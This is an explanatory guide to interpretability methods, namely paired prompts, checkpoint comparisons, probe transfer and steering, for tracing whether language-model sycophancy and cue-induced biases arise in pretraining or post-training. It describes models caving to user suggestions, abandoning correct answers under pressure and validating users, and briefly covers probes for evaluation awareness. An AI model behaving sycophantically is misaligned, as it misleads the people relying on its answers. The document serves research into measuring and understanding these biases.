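# Testing whether a language model's bias existed before post-training by comparing internal activations

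## What it means for a bias to exist before post-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers train chat assistants in two phases. Pretraining fits the network to a very large body of text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Many assistants have biases, meaning that something irrelevant in the prompt changes their answer. Researchers can try to find out which phase a bias comes from by comparing the numbers the model computes internally before and after post-training.

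Suppose a chat model answers a multiple-choice question correctly. The user then asks the same question again but adds "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong, and the model answers B. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call the added sentence a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving real evidence for it, and they call the switch caving. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to the chat version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and to its base model, which is the checkpoint (saved copy of the network) after pretraining and before any post-training. The chat version caved about 5,950 times and the base model 11 times, so post-training seems to have created the bias.

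### Why behaviour does not settle the origin

A base model can fail to cave for reasons unrelated to the bias. To cave, a model must first answer correctly, and base models often cannot do so in the chat format, which uses special markers for user and assistant turns. Four of the six base models in the October study by Gupta and colleagues rarely answered correctly in that format, but most of the base models did follow cues in plain text. A base model could also encode the bias without acting on it, as Gupta and colleagues pointed out in July. Its answers would then look the same as those of a model that doesn't encode the bias.

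Similar behaviour in the two models is no more conclusive than different behaviour. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages and measured how far each checkpoint gave up its verdict on a moral question when a user disputed it. Most lineages already yielded before post-training, and the average amount of yielding changed by a median of only 11 percentage points, up or down, between the base and final models. But in the six released models tested, the base model was a poor guide to which questions the released model would yield on. Its pattern of yielding removed at most 15% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure, while the pattern from the same model's checkpoint after preference training removed 85% to 98%. The claim that a bias "existed before" can therefore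 be true of its average size but largely false of which questions it affects.

### Checkpoints, activations and the tools for comparing them

Post-training usually runs in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards outputs, for instance when they reach a result that a program can check. Tülu 3, an open recipe that starts from Llama-3.1-8B, uses all three in that order, with a public checkpoint after each. Here, a tuned model is any checkpoint after post-training has begun.

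Pretraining and post-training are not always sharply separated, because some developers mix instruction-style data into the later part of pretraining. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, Huang and Cai found that the effect of a user's contrary opinion jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps of adding such data, before any post-training. A bias in a base model may therefore still come from assistant-like text.

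At each layer, a language model computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. Most studies use the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Post-training normally changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so the base and tuned models produce activations of the same size for the same prompt, and researchers can compare them layer by layer.

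Nobody can interpret 4,096 raw numbers by eye, so researchers look for directions. A direction is a unit vector along which some property varies. The common recipe takes the mean activation over prompts with the property, μ₁, and the mean over prompts without it, μ₀, and scales the difference to length one:

d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The dot product h · d gives a score for any new activation h. For caving, μ₁ would be the mean activation on prompts where the model caved, and μ₀ the mean activation on prompts where it kept the right answer.

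A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property from activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, training on labelled examples sets W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Since a probe can detect something that merely accompanies the property, careful researchers also run a control, such as training the same kind of probe on random labels.

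Researchers can change activations as well as read them. In steering, they replace h with h + αd while the model runs and check whether the answer changes. The number α sets the strength and sign of the added term. In patching, they replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run.

Probes and difference-of-means directions require a property chosen in advance, but a sparse dictionary does not. It learns a long list of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them, ideally with each latent representing one concept. A sparse autoencoder does this for one model, and a crosscoder does it for two models at once, with a separate set of directions for each.

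Model diffing compares the internals of two checkpoints to study what training changed. As Barez and colleagues define it, a difference can be a feature or circuit (a group of components that together carry out a computation) that only one model has, or one that both models have but use differently. Much of the work on where a bias comes from involves distinguishing these two cases.

### Concept, association and use

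The phrase "a bias in the activations" can refer to three claims of very different strength. A model may represent a concept, such as the gender of the person asking or an opinion the user has stated. It may also link that concept to a judgement, so that changing only the person's gender shifts the model's internal estimate of their competence. Finally, it may use that link when it answers. Representing the concept is not in itself a bias, because a model that could not represent gender would have trouble choosing pronouns.

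Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested separately whether three tuned models link demographic terms to expertise and whether they use that link in their answers. They built an expertise direction from the difference between sentences in which a user claims long study of a topic and sentences in which the user claims to be a beginner. Then they took 2,000 work-related questions from 20 occupations, added a short phrase about the user to each, and varied only the demographic term in that phrase. The models' expertise scores shifted with terms that have no bearing on competence. The reading level of the answers, which they used to measure behaviour, shifted with fewer of these terms, mainly those about income. The results on race and gender are the least secure, because the text describes differences in the expertise score while the caption to the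 main chart reports no significant ones.

To test whether the model uses its expertise estimate, Fuentes and Mueller steered along the same direction in a hiring task. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it. The expertise estimate can therefore change decisions, but this test doesn't show whether a demographic term shifts the estimate enough to change them in ordinary use. The study also included no base models, so it leaves open whether the link between demographic terms and expertise came from pretraining or post-training.

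A probe can recover information that plays no part in the model's answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right candidate with an accuracy of 0.739, or 37 times chance, on trials where the model had output the wrong one. Activations can also affect the answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects and found that patching middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information there. In the final layer, probes on the object tokens recovered the count well, but patching had no effect on the prediction.

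Deleting the information is one way to test whether the model uses it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the component of h along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w, and measures how the model's answers change. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that this work found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information. If the answers don't change, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because a redundant copy elsewhere in the network can maintain the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues note.

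### Four possible findings

When a tuned model shows a bias, comparing it with its base model can give one of four results. In the table, "the link" means the association between an irrelevant concept and a judgement.

| Finding | Base activations | Tuned activations | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and used | The link is decodable, and removing it changes the base model's answers | Much the same direction, with a similar effect on answers | Both models show the bias, if the base model can handle the prompt format |
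| Present but unused, then surfaced | The link is about as decodable as in the tuned model, but removing it leaves the answers alone | The same direction, and removing it now changes the answers | Only the tuned model shows the bias |
| Weakly present, then amplified or turned | A faint signal, above the control but far below the tuned model's, perhaps along another direction | A strong signal that affects answers | The base model shows the bias seldom or mildly, the tuned model often |
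| Absent, then built | No link above the control by any method, though the concept may be there | A link with no counterpart in the base model, which affects answers | Only the tuned model shows the bias, whatever the format |

Real cases do not always fit a single row. For example, a bias that is already present and used can still grow. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models that answer "male" despite a gender signal in their middle layers. This pattern appeared with and without instruction tuning, but instruction tuning amplified it.

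Whether a base model "uses" a link can also depend on the prompt's format. In their October study, Gupta and colleagues traced caving to a few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, which the base models already had. About 200 generic assistant examples were enough to activate these heads in chat format. The bias was therefore already present and used in plain text, but surfaced later in chat format. In their July study, Gupta and colleagues instead described a weak base signal that tuning amplified three- to fivefold and reoriented. The two papers share three researchers and a benchmark, yet their results put the same bias in different rows. This is partly a matter of definition. If the base model's signal is faint and almost at right angles to the tuned model's, one can reasonably call it either the seed of the bias or something different.

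Absence is the hardest of the four to establish. A probe may score low only because it is too simple, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing. Sparse dictionaries can make features look new when they are not. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) found thousands of latents that seemed to exist only in the chat version of Google's Gemma-2 2B, but most turned out to be present in both models at different strengths.

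Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a different sparsity method in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* and obtained latents that look more genuinely specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information, others to personal questions or to different reasons for refusing a request. These may be features that post-training created, although none is a bias of the kind discussed here. The paper's test only checks whether the chat model's direction helps explain the base model's activations, so the base model might carry similar information along another direction.

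### The early case for reuse

Several studies from 2023 and 2024 suggested that fine-tuning mostly reuses mechanisms built during pretraining. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small models trained to count certain letters in a string and then fine-tuned to count one particular letter. In some set-ups the fine-tuned model had learned only a "wrapper" over its old ability, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama-7B recalls which box holds which object. A circuit of 72 attention heads found in the base model recovered 88% to 97% of the performance of three fine-tuned versions, though the two versions tuned on arithmetic had larger circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original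 one. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-2 medium after DPO had cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weight vectors that promote toxic words had barely changed, but small shifts across the layers kept the model from activating them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) then showed that this account was incomplete. Across four models, reduced activation of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, and the rest came from shifts spread over many other neurons. These studies cover two skills and the suppression of an unwanted behaviour, which are quite different from a bias that appears only in the assistant. In 2025, Minder and colleagues still wrote that conclusive evidence for the general claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing mechanisms "remains elusive".

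## Choosing the checkpoints and measuring the bias in each

Researchers build probes and directions from prompts on which a bias did or did not appear, so they have to measure the bias before they compare activations. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer, choose the checkpoints, and run the same pairs on each checkpoint. For each checkpoint, they record the average size of the bias and which pairs show it.

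### Measuring the bias with paired prompts

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions, each with and without an added first line such as "I think the answer is B". It also included a control version that only mentioned B as one of the listed options. This bare mention produced between half and all of the shift towards B that a professor's endorsement produced. Without the control, this effect of seeing the letter would be mistaken for deference to an expert.

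The usual score is the flip rate, the share of correctly answered questions on which the model caves. This mixes how hard the suggestion pushes with how firmly the model held its answer. Let a be the model's own answer and x the suggested one, with p₀ the probabilities before the suggestion and p those after it:

lead = log p₀(a) − log p₀(x)

push = lead − [log p(a) − log p(x)]

The answer can flip to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. A tuned model can therefore flip less often than its base model even though the suggestion moves it just as much. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (Yao et al., 2026) reports a similar conclusion from comparing base and instruction-tuned models from six families in one fixed format.

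To separate the two quantities, Yao and colleagues sorted the questions into fifths by lead and compared checkpoints at equal lead. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Across ten comparisons between kinds of suggestion, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, the same kind had more influence on the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a stated answer, the three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every tuned checkpoint gave them up more often than its base. Researchers studying "sycophancy" therefore need to specify which of these behaviours they mean, since they seem to have different origins.

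### Choosing the checkpoints

The comparison requires at least a base model and its final tuned version. Comparing the two can show that something changed during post-training, but not at which stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) included OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus because their training data are known and their developers released checkpoints after each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, chose OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 for much the same reason.

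Even these pipelines complicate the choice of checkpoints. According to the technical report *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 7B base model is an average of three checkpoints, so no single training run produced it. Huang and Cai note that OLMo 3's Instruct route starts from a checkpoint on its Think route, which trains the model to reason at length.

| Pipeline | Order of the main checkpoints | Complication |
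|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Base, SFT, DPO, RL | The base is an average of three checkpoints |
| OLMo 3 7B | Base, then SFT, DPO and RL on the Instruct and Think routes; RL-Zero applies RL straight to the base | Instruct starts from the Think SFT checkpoint |
| Tülu 3 8B | Llama-3.1-8B base, SFT, DPO, RL | The base model's pretraining data are not public |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Base, SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment stage | RL comes before DPO |
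| SmolLM3 3B | Base, mid-training, SFT, preference training, final | The final model merges the preference-trained checkpoint with a long-context one |

Comparing several models tuned from the same base is also useful. Meta's Instruct model, Tülu 3 8B and Hermes-3 8B all start from Llama-3.1-8B. If a bias came from the base model, all three should show it on similar questions.

### Where pretraining ends

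The comparison also depends on what the developer calls the base model. In *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating base models, pretraining includes "mid-training", a later phase on a smaller and more specialised dataset. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that "mid-training" has no standard definition.

OLMo 3 shows how much instruction-style text a base model may have trained on before post-training. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the contents of the 100 billion tokens used in mid-training. About 1.1% came from the SFT data for Tülu 3, and another 5.0% came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. Synthetic reasoning traces made up at least another 7%. The OLMo 3 base model has therefore trained on some of the same examples used to turn Llama-3.1-8B into the Tülu 3 assistant. OLMo 2's mid-training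 data also include FLAN.

In SmolLM3, by contrast, the stage labelled mid-training comes after the released base model, so the label can refer to training before or after the base checkpoint. If earlier checkpoints are available, it makes sense to include the last one from before instruction-style data were added. If the bias is present in the released base model but not in that earlier checkpoint, it arose before post-training, but perhaps not from ordinary text.

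### Following the average amount through training

Huang and Cai made this kind of comparison across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Each trial began with a short moral story, such as one whose narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same starting point even if it would have answered differently. They ran every story once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable".

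The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without naming another, or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again. Finally, the researchers read the probabilities of the two verdict words in the model's next answer. From these they calculated two measures, each averaged over both planted verdicts:

capitulation = P(verdict changes | opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes | neutral remark)

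deference = ½ [P("wrong" | user says wrong) − P("wrong" | user says acceptable)]

Capitulation measures how much more often the model abandons its verdict under pressure than after a neutral remark. Deference measures how far the answer follows the user's words, whatever the first verdict was. The neutral remark is needed because models also change their verdicts without pressure. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the average probability of a change after the neutral remark was 0.46.

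The mid-training jump in OLMo-3 7B described earlier was in capitulation. Over the same 2,000 steps, deference rose from 0.21 to 0.43. Capitulation to a bare challenge rose about 2,000 steps later, from −0.03 to 0.17. Deference to an opinion in a single prompt, with no earlier verdict, stayed at about 0.33. The new data seem to have changed how the model handled disagreement in a conversation more than how it treated an opinion in the prompt. This fits the distinction Yao and colleagues drew, except that here the conversational behaviour appeared before post-training. The study shows when the jump happened, but it cannot prove that the instruction data caused it, because several things change together between training stages.

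Capitulation changed differently in other lineages. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 during pretraining, then rose from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. Its pretraining data also included instruction-style sources, so such text does not always produce capitulation. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its first public checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints.

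The two studies' findings on base models still differ. Huang and Cai found capitulation before post-training in most lineages, whereas Yao and colleagues found little of it under a bare challenge. The two teams tested different sets of models and questions. Yao and colleagues also challenged each model's own answer in the chat format, while Huang and Cai planted the answer and marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. Running both designs on the same checkpoints would show which difference matters.

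### Following the pattern across questions

Two checkpoints can yield equally often but on different questions. To test for this, Huang and Cai calculated capitulation separately for each of 240 stories, which gave every checkpoint an item map. They then measured how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicted the released model's map:

I = 1 − SSE(profile + map) / SSE(profile)

SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on stories left out of the fitting. The profile is 16 numbers per story that describe how the earlier checkpoint answers without pressure. A score of 0 means adding the earlier map to this profile doesn't reduce the error, and a score of 1 means it removes all the remaining error. The results below cover six released models from the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

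| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Score for the released model's item map |
|---|---|
| Base model | At most 0.15 |
| Best sibling from the same base | At most 0.44 |
| The model's own SFT checkpoint | 0.41 to 0.92 |
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 to 0.98 |

Two models built from the same base can respond very differently to an opposing opinion. In the peanut story, such an opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes-3 8B, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's Instruct model.

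Models trained by RL straight from the base are an exception. For the five such OLMo-3 7B models, the base model's score was between 0.33 and 0.94 on a map that combined all the types of pressure. The scores were highest for the models trained on mathematics and code. The exception is weaker in the chat format, where the scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.76. Skipping SFT and DPO may therefore preserve much of the base model's pattern, but not in every format or for every training task.

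Pretraining can supply a general tendency to yield, while post-training determines which questions bring it out. The tuned model then inherits the amount of bias but shows it in a new pattern. For example, a base model and its tuned version might each yield on 30 of 100 questions, with only 10 questions in common. Their average bias would be the same, but the base model would be a poor guide to where the tuned model fails. Huang and Cai used other models to identify the fifth of stories on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. Precision was 90% with its DPO checkpoint and 50% with a sibling model, compared with the 20% expected from random selection.

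The distinction between how much a model yields and which questions it yields on affects what a comparison of activations can show. A probe can test for the pattern if it is trained to predict which questions the tuned model yields on, but steering may reveal only the amount. When Huang and Cai added a probe direction to the activations, the amount of yielding changed more than it did with random directions, but the pattern did not move towards that of the released Think model. Removing a single probe direction left the pattern almost intact.

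They also tested whether base models contain information about the later pattern that their answers do not reveal. Adding the base model's activations to the prediction removed a further 7% of the error for the OLMo-3 7B models and 17% to 18% for the 32B models. However, activations from unrelated models also reduced the error, and the upper end of their typical range was between 3% and 11%. The base models' uncertainty intervals reached that range, so this is only weak evidence that the pattern already existed in the base models' activations.

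### When a base model's answers are hard to score

Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to track sycophancy through three pipelines. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after a rebuttal. The opinion benchmark by Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with a view in the user's biography, where 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT uses requests for advice and other personal posts to measure whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. All figures below are percentages.

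| Benchmark | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
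| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoints after preference training. This is good evidence that preference training alone did not cause the bias, at least in these pipelines. It is weaker evidence about how much of the bias came from pretraining and how much from SFT. Base models scored highest on SycEval and lowest on ELEPHANT, so the apparent origin depends on the benchmark.

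The base models' scores are also the least reliable. Many of their ELEPHANT answers were repetitive or did not address the user's situation, so Yang and colleagues used another language model to filter them. Only 15% to 48% of the base models' answers passed, compared with over 90% for most tuned checkpoints. On the open-ended advice questions, filtering raised the OLMo 3 base model's validation rate from 26.4% to 47.1%. The increase from base to SFT was then about 37 points, down from about 57. However, filtering also meant that the two checkpoints were compared on different sets of questions.

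A well-formed answer can also be meaningless. In one test, the models judged whether the author of a post was at fault, using posts where an online community had already blamed the author. OLMo 3's base model sided with the author 99.7% of the time, and SmolLM3's base model did so 0.2% of the time. Each model gave almost always the same label whatever the post said, so these rates don't show that the first model is extremely sycophantic or that the second isn't sycophantic at all.

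SycEval has a related weakness because its protocol has no neutral second turn, so some of the high base scores may reflect unstable answers rather than a response to the user. The choice of questions and rebuttals can also change which stage seems responsible. In OLMo 3, Yang and colleagues found that SycEval scores rose only 3.3 points after DPO. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 gave up correct answers 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. They used 11 different challenges and 1,000 questions that every model in their study had first answered correctly. For Tülu 3, both studies found a decrease after DPO.

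Yang and colleagues also used activations to look for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They computed a sycophancy direction from the final model's activations on 450 opinion questions and measured how strongly each dataset aligned with it. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples or higher in two of the three families, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But the direction may partly capture an agreeable tone. Steering strongly along it made the models answer "Agree" even when siding with the user meant answering "Disagree", and the highest-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased". Much of the SFT data also came from other models that had already gone through preference training, so preferences may have influenced it indirectly.

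### A checklist before comparing activations

- Use identical tokens. Give both checkpoints exactly the same text, including the speaker labels. If the chat format disrupts the base model, run both checkpoints in plain text as well.
- Match the items. Score the same questions at every checkpoint, and if an answer is unusable at one checkpoint, drop that question from all of them.
- Check the base model's comprehension. Huang and Cai required an AUROC of at least 0.8 on 102 stories with known answers. Yao and colleagues left the OLMo-2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.
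- Add a neutral control turn. Subtract the changes that occur after a neutral remark from those that occur under pressure. For a cue in a single prompt, use a bare mention of the same option.

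## Applying a probe trained on one checkpoint to another

Probe transfer is the simplest way to compare two checkpoints internally. Researchers train a probe on one checkpoint's activations and apply it unchanged to the other's. If a probe trained on the base model still works on the tuned model, both models represent the information it detects in a similar form.

A probe trained on one checkpoint can be applied to the other because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, point out that independently trained models can use different coordinates even when their activations have the same number of dimensions. A probe trained on the raw activations of one such model cannot be applied directly to another.

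### The procedure

1. Collect activations. Run both checkpoints on identical tokens and save the residual stream at the same layer and token position, such as the last token of the prompt.
2. Label the prompts. The label can describe the prompt (harmful or harmless) or the model's behaviour (caved or did not cave). If the base model almost never shows the bias, researchers can borrow the tuned model's labels, as Gupta and colleagues did in July.
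3. Fit the probe on part of the data. Use either the difference between the two class means or a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each coordinate.
4. Test it on held-out data. Keep variants of the same question together, so that the probe cannot score well by recognising a topic from training. Choose the layer without looking at the test data.
5. Apply the probe to the other checkpoint's activations on the same held-out prompts, without refitting it.
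6. Train a new probe on the other checkpoint with the same prompts. Its score shows how well this type of probe can do there.

Then repeat the procedure in the opposite direction, starting with a probe trained on the tuned model.

Logistic regression usually works on standardised activations. For coordinate i, with mean mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ over the training prompts, the probe computes

zᵢ = (hᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ  and  score = w · z + b

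where w holds the weights and b is an offset. When the probe moves to another checkpoint, researchers can keep the old means and standard deviations or recalculate them. Keeping them tests whether the whole probe is reusable. Recalculating them, as *Represented but misread* did, tests only whether the direction still separates the classes.

### Reading the two-by-two table

The procedure gives four scores. In the labels below, B is the base model, T is the tuned model, and the arrow points from the checkpoint the probe was trained on to the one it was tested on.

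| | Tested on base activations | Tested on tuned activations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on base | B→B: can a probe find the property before post-training? | B→T: does the base probe still work after post-training? |
| Probe trained on tuned | T→B: does the tuned model's direction already work in the base model? | T→T: can a probe find the property after post-training? |

The pattern across the four cells matters more than any single score.

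| B→B | B→T | T→B | T→T | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | Both models carry the property along similar directions | Whether the prompt's wording alone gives the same result |
| High | Low | Low | High | Both models carry it, but in different coordinates | Whether realigning the activations restores transfer |
| High | High | Low | High | The base signal survived, but the tuned probe also relies on something newer | Whether T→T is clearly higher than B→T |
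| Just above chance | Above chance | Just above chance | High | Post-training amplified a faint signal | Whether the base score exceeds the controls |
| Chance | Chance | Chance | High | Post-training may have built the signal | Other layers, positions and types of probe |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Post-training removed the information from this position | Other token positions |

If T→B is much higher than B→B, the base probe probably had too few examples or unreliable labels, since the base activations evidently contain the information.

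### Transfer in four model families

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probe transfer from four base models to two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

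The probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so the study concerns a property of the prompt, not a bias in the model's answers. The probes were trained on prompts from XSTest, which contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both classes include alarming words. For example, XSTest pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person.

Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt. He left out the chat format so that all models received the same tokens. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group it was not trained on. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight tests and the angle by which the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated.

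| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
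| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the transferred probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. This is good evidence that a base model's probe can still work after extensive fine-tuning, though small losses remain possible. For the distilled Llama model, the 95% interval includes losses of up to 0.034, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight tests share most of their training data.

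Tsatsos did not report how the successors' probes performed on the base models, so these results fill three of the four cells. The missing cell is often the most useful for finding the origin of a bias, because it shows whether the direction found in the biased model already worked before post-training.

### Why a rotation may not affect the probe

A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along its weight vector w. Any change at right angles to w has a dot product of zero with w, so the score stays the same.

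Suppose a model has only two coordinates, and the mean activations of unsafe and safe prompts differ by (2, 0). Each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe uses only the first coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.92. Fine-tuning then changes the difference to (2, 1.2), which rotates its direction by 31°. The gap along the first coordinate is still 2, so the old probe's AUROC remains 0.92. A new probe that also uses the second coordinate reaches 0.95.

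Tsatsos found a similar pattern. The transferred probes performed about as well on the fine-tuned successors as on the base models, but probes trained on the successors did better in all eight cases. A rotation can therefore mean that fine-tuning added a second source of information without disturbing the first.

### Why angles need a common scale

The rotation can be measured by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. But a few coordinates in the residual stream have very large values and can dominate this calculation. Without rescaling, the cosine between the base and distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B directions varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out.

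He therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations would put the two directions in slightly different coordinate systems. The choice made little difference, changing the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he used.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared directions across the training stages of OLMo 3. Each direction separated prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an AI evaluator. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later checkpoints was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model. Among the SFT, DPO and final Think checkpoints, it was at least 0.998, so most of the rotation happened during SFT. SFT also improved how well the direction separated test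 prompts from ordinary ones. But the cosines were computed from unscaled activations, so a few large coordinates may have affected them.

Comparing the weights of two trained probes is less informative than testing whether one transfers. In Tsatsos's study, the base and distilled models' probes had cosine similarities of only 0.67 to 0.77, even though the base probes transferred well. Two probes trained on the same model can also have different weights, and he did not measure by how much.

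### How much of the separation survives

AUROC can hide the size of a loss because the scale is compressed near 1. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, researchers can convert AUROC into d′, the distance between the class means divided by that spread:

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the distilled Llama-3.1-8B model, the calculation is:

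- Transferred probe: √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) = 1.414 × 1.265 = 1.79
- Model's own probe: √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.930) = 1.414 × 1.476 = 2.09
- Share kept: 1.79 / 2.09 = 0.86

So the transferred probe kept about 86% of the separation available in the distilled model. Tsatsos reports 88% because he calculated the share separately for each of the eight tests and averaged the results.

We can compare this with a prediction from the angle. If each class formed a round cloud and the rotation were the only problem, the probe would keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which for this model is cos 35.1° = 0.82. The two-coordinate example above fits this rule exactly, since the old probe keeps 2 / 2.33 = 0.86 of the separation and cos 31° is also 0.86.

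In all four distilled models, the probe kept 6 to 16 percentage points more than predicted from the angle. This suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and did not reflect useful new information. The evidence is weak, however, because the interval for the Llama model extends about 19 points on either side, and among the instruction-tuned models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less.

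### Controls

A high transfer score can have several uninteresting explanations, and each needs its own control.

| Control | What researchers do | What it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | Train a classifier on word or character counts from the same prompts | The probe adds nothing to the wording |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the training labels at random and refit the probe | The procedure gives high scores whatever the labels |
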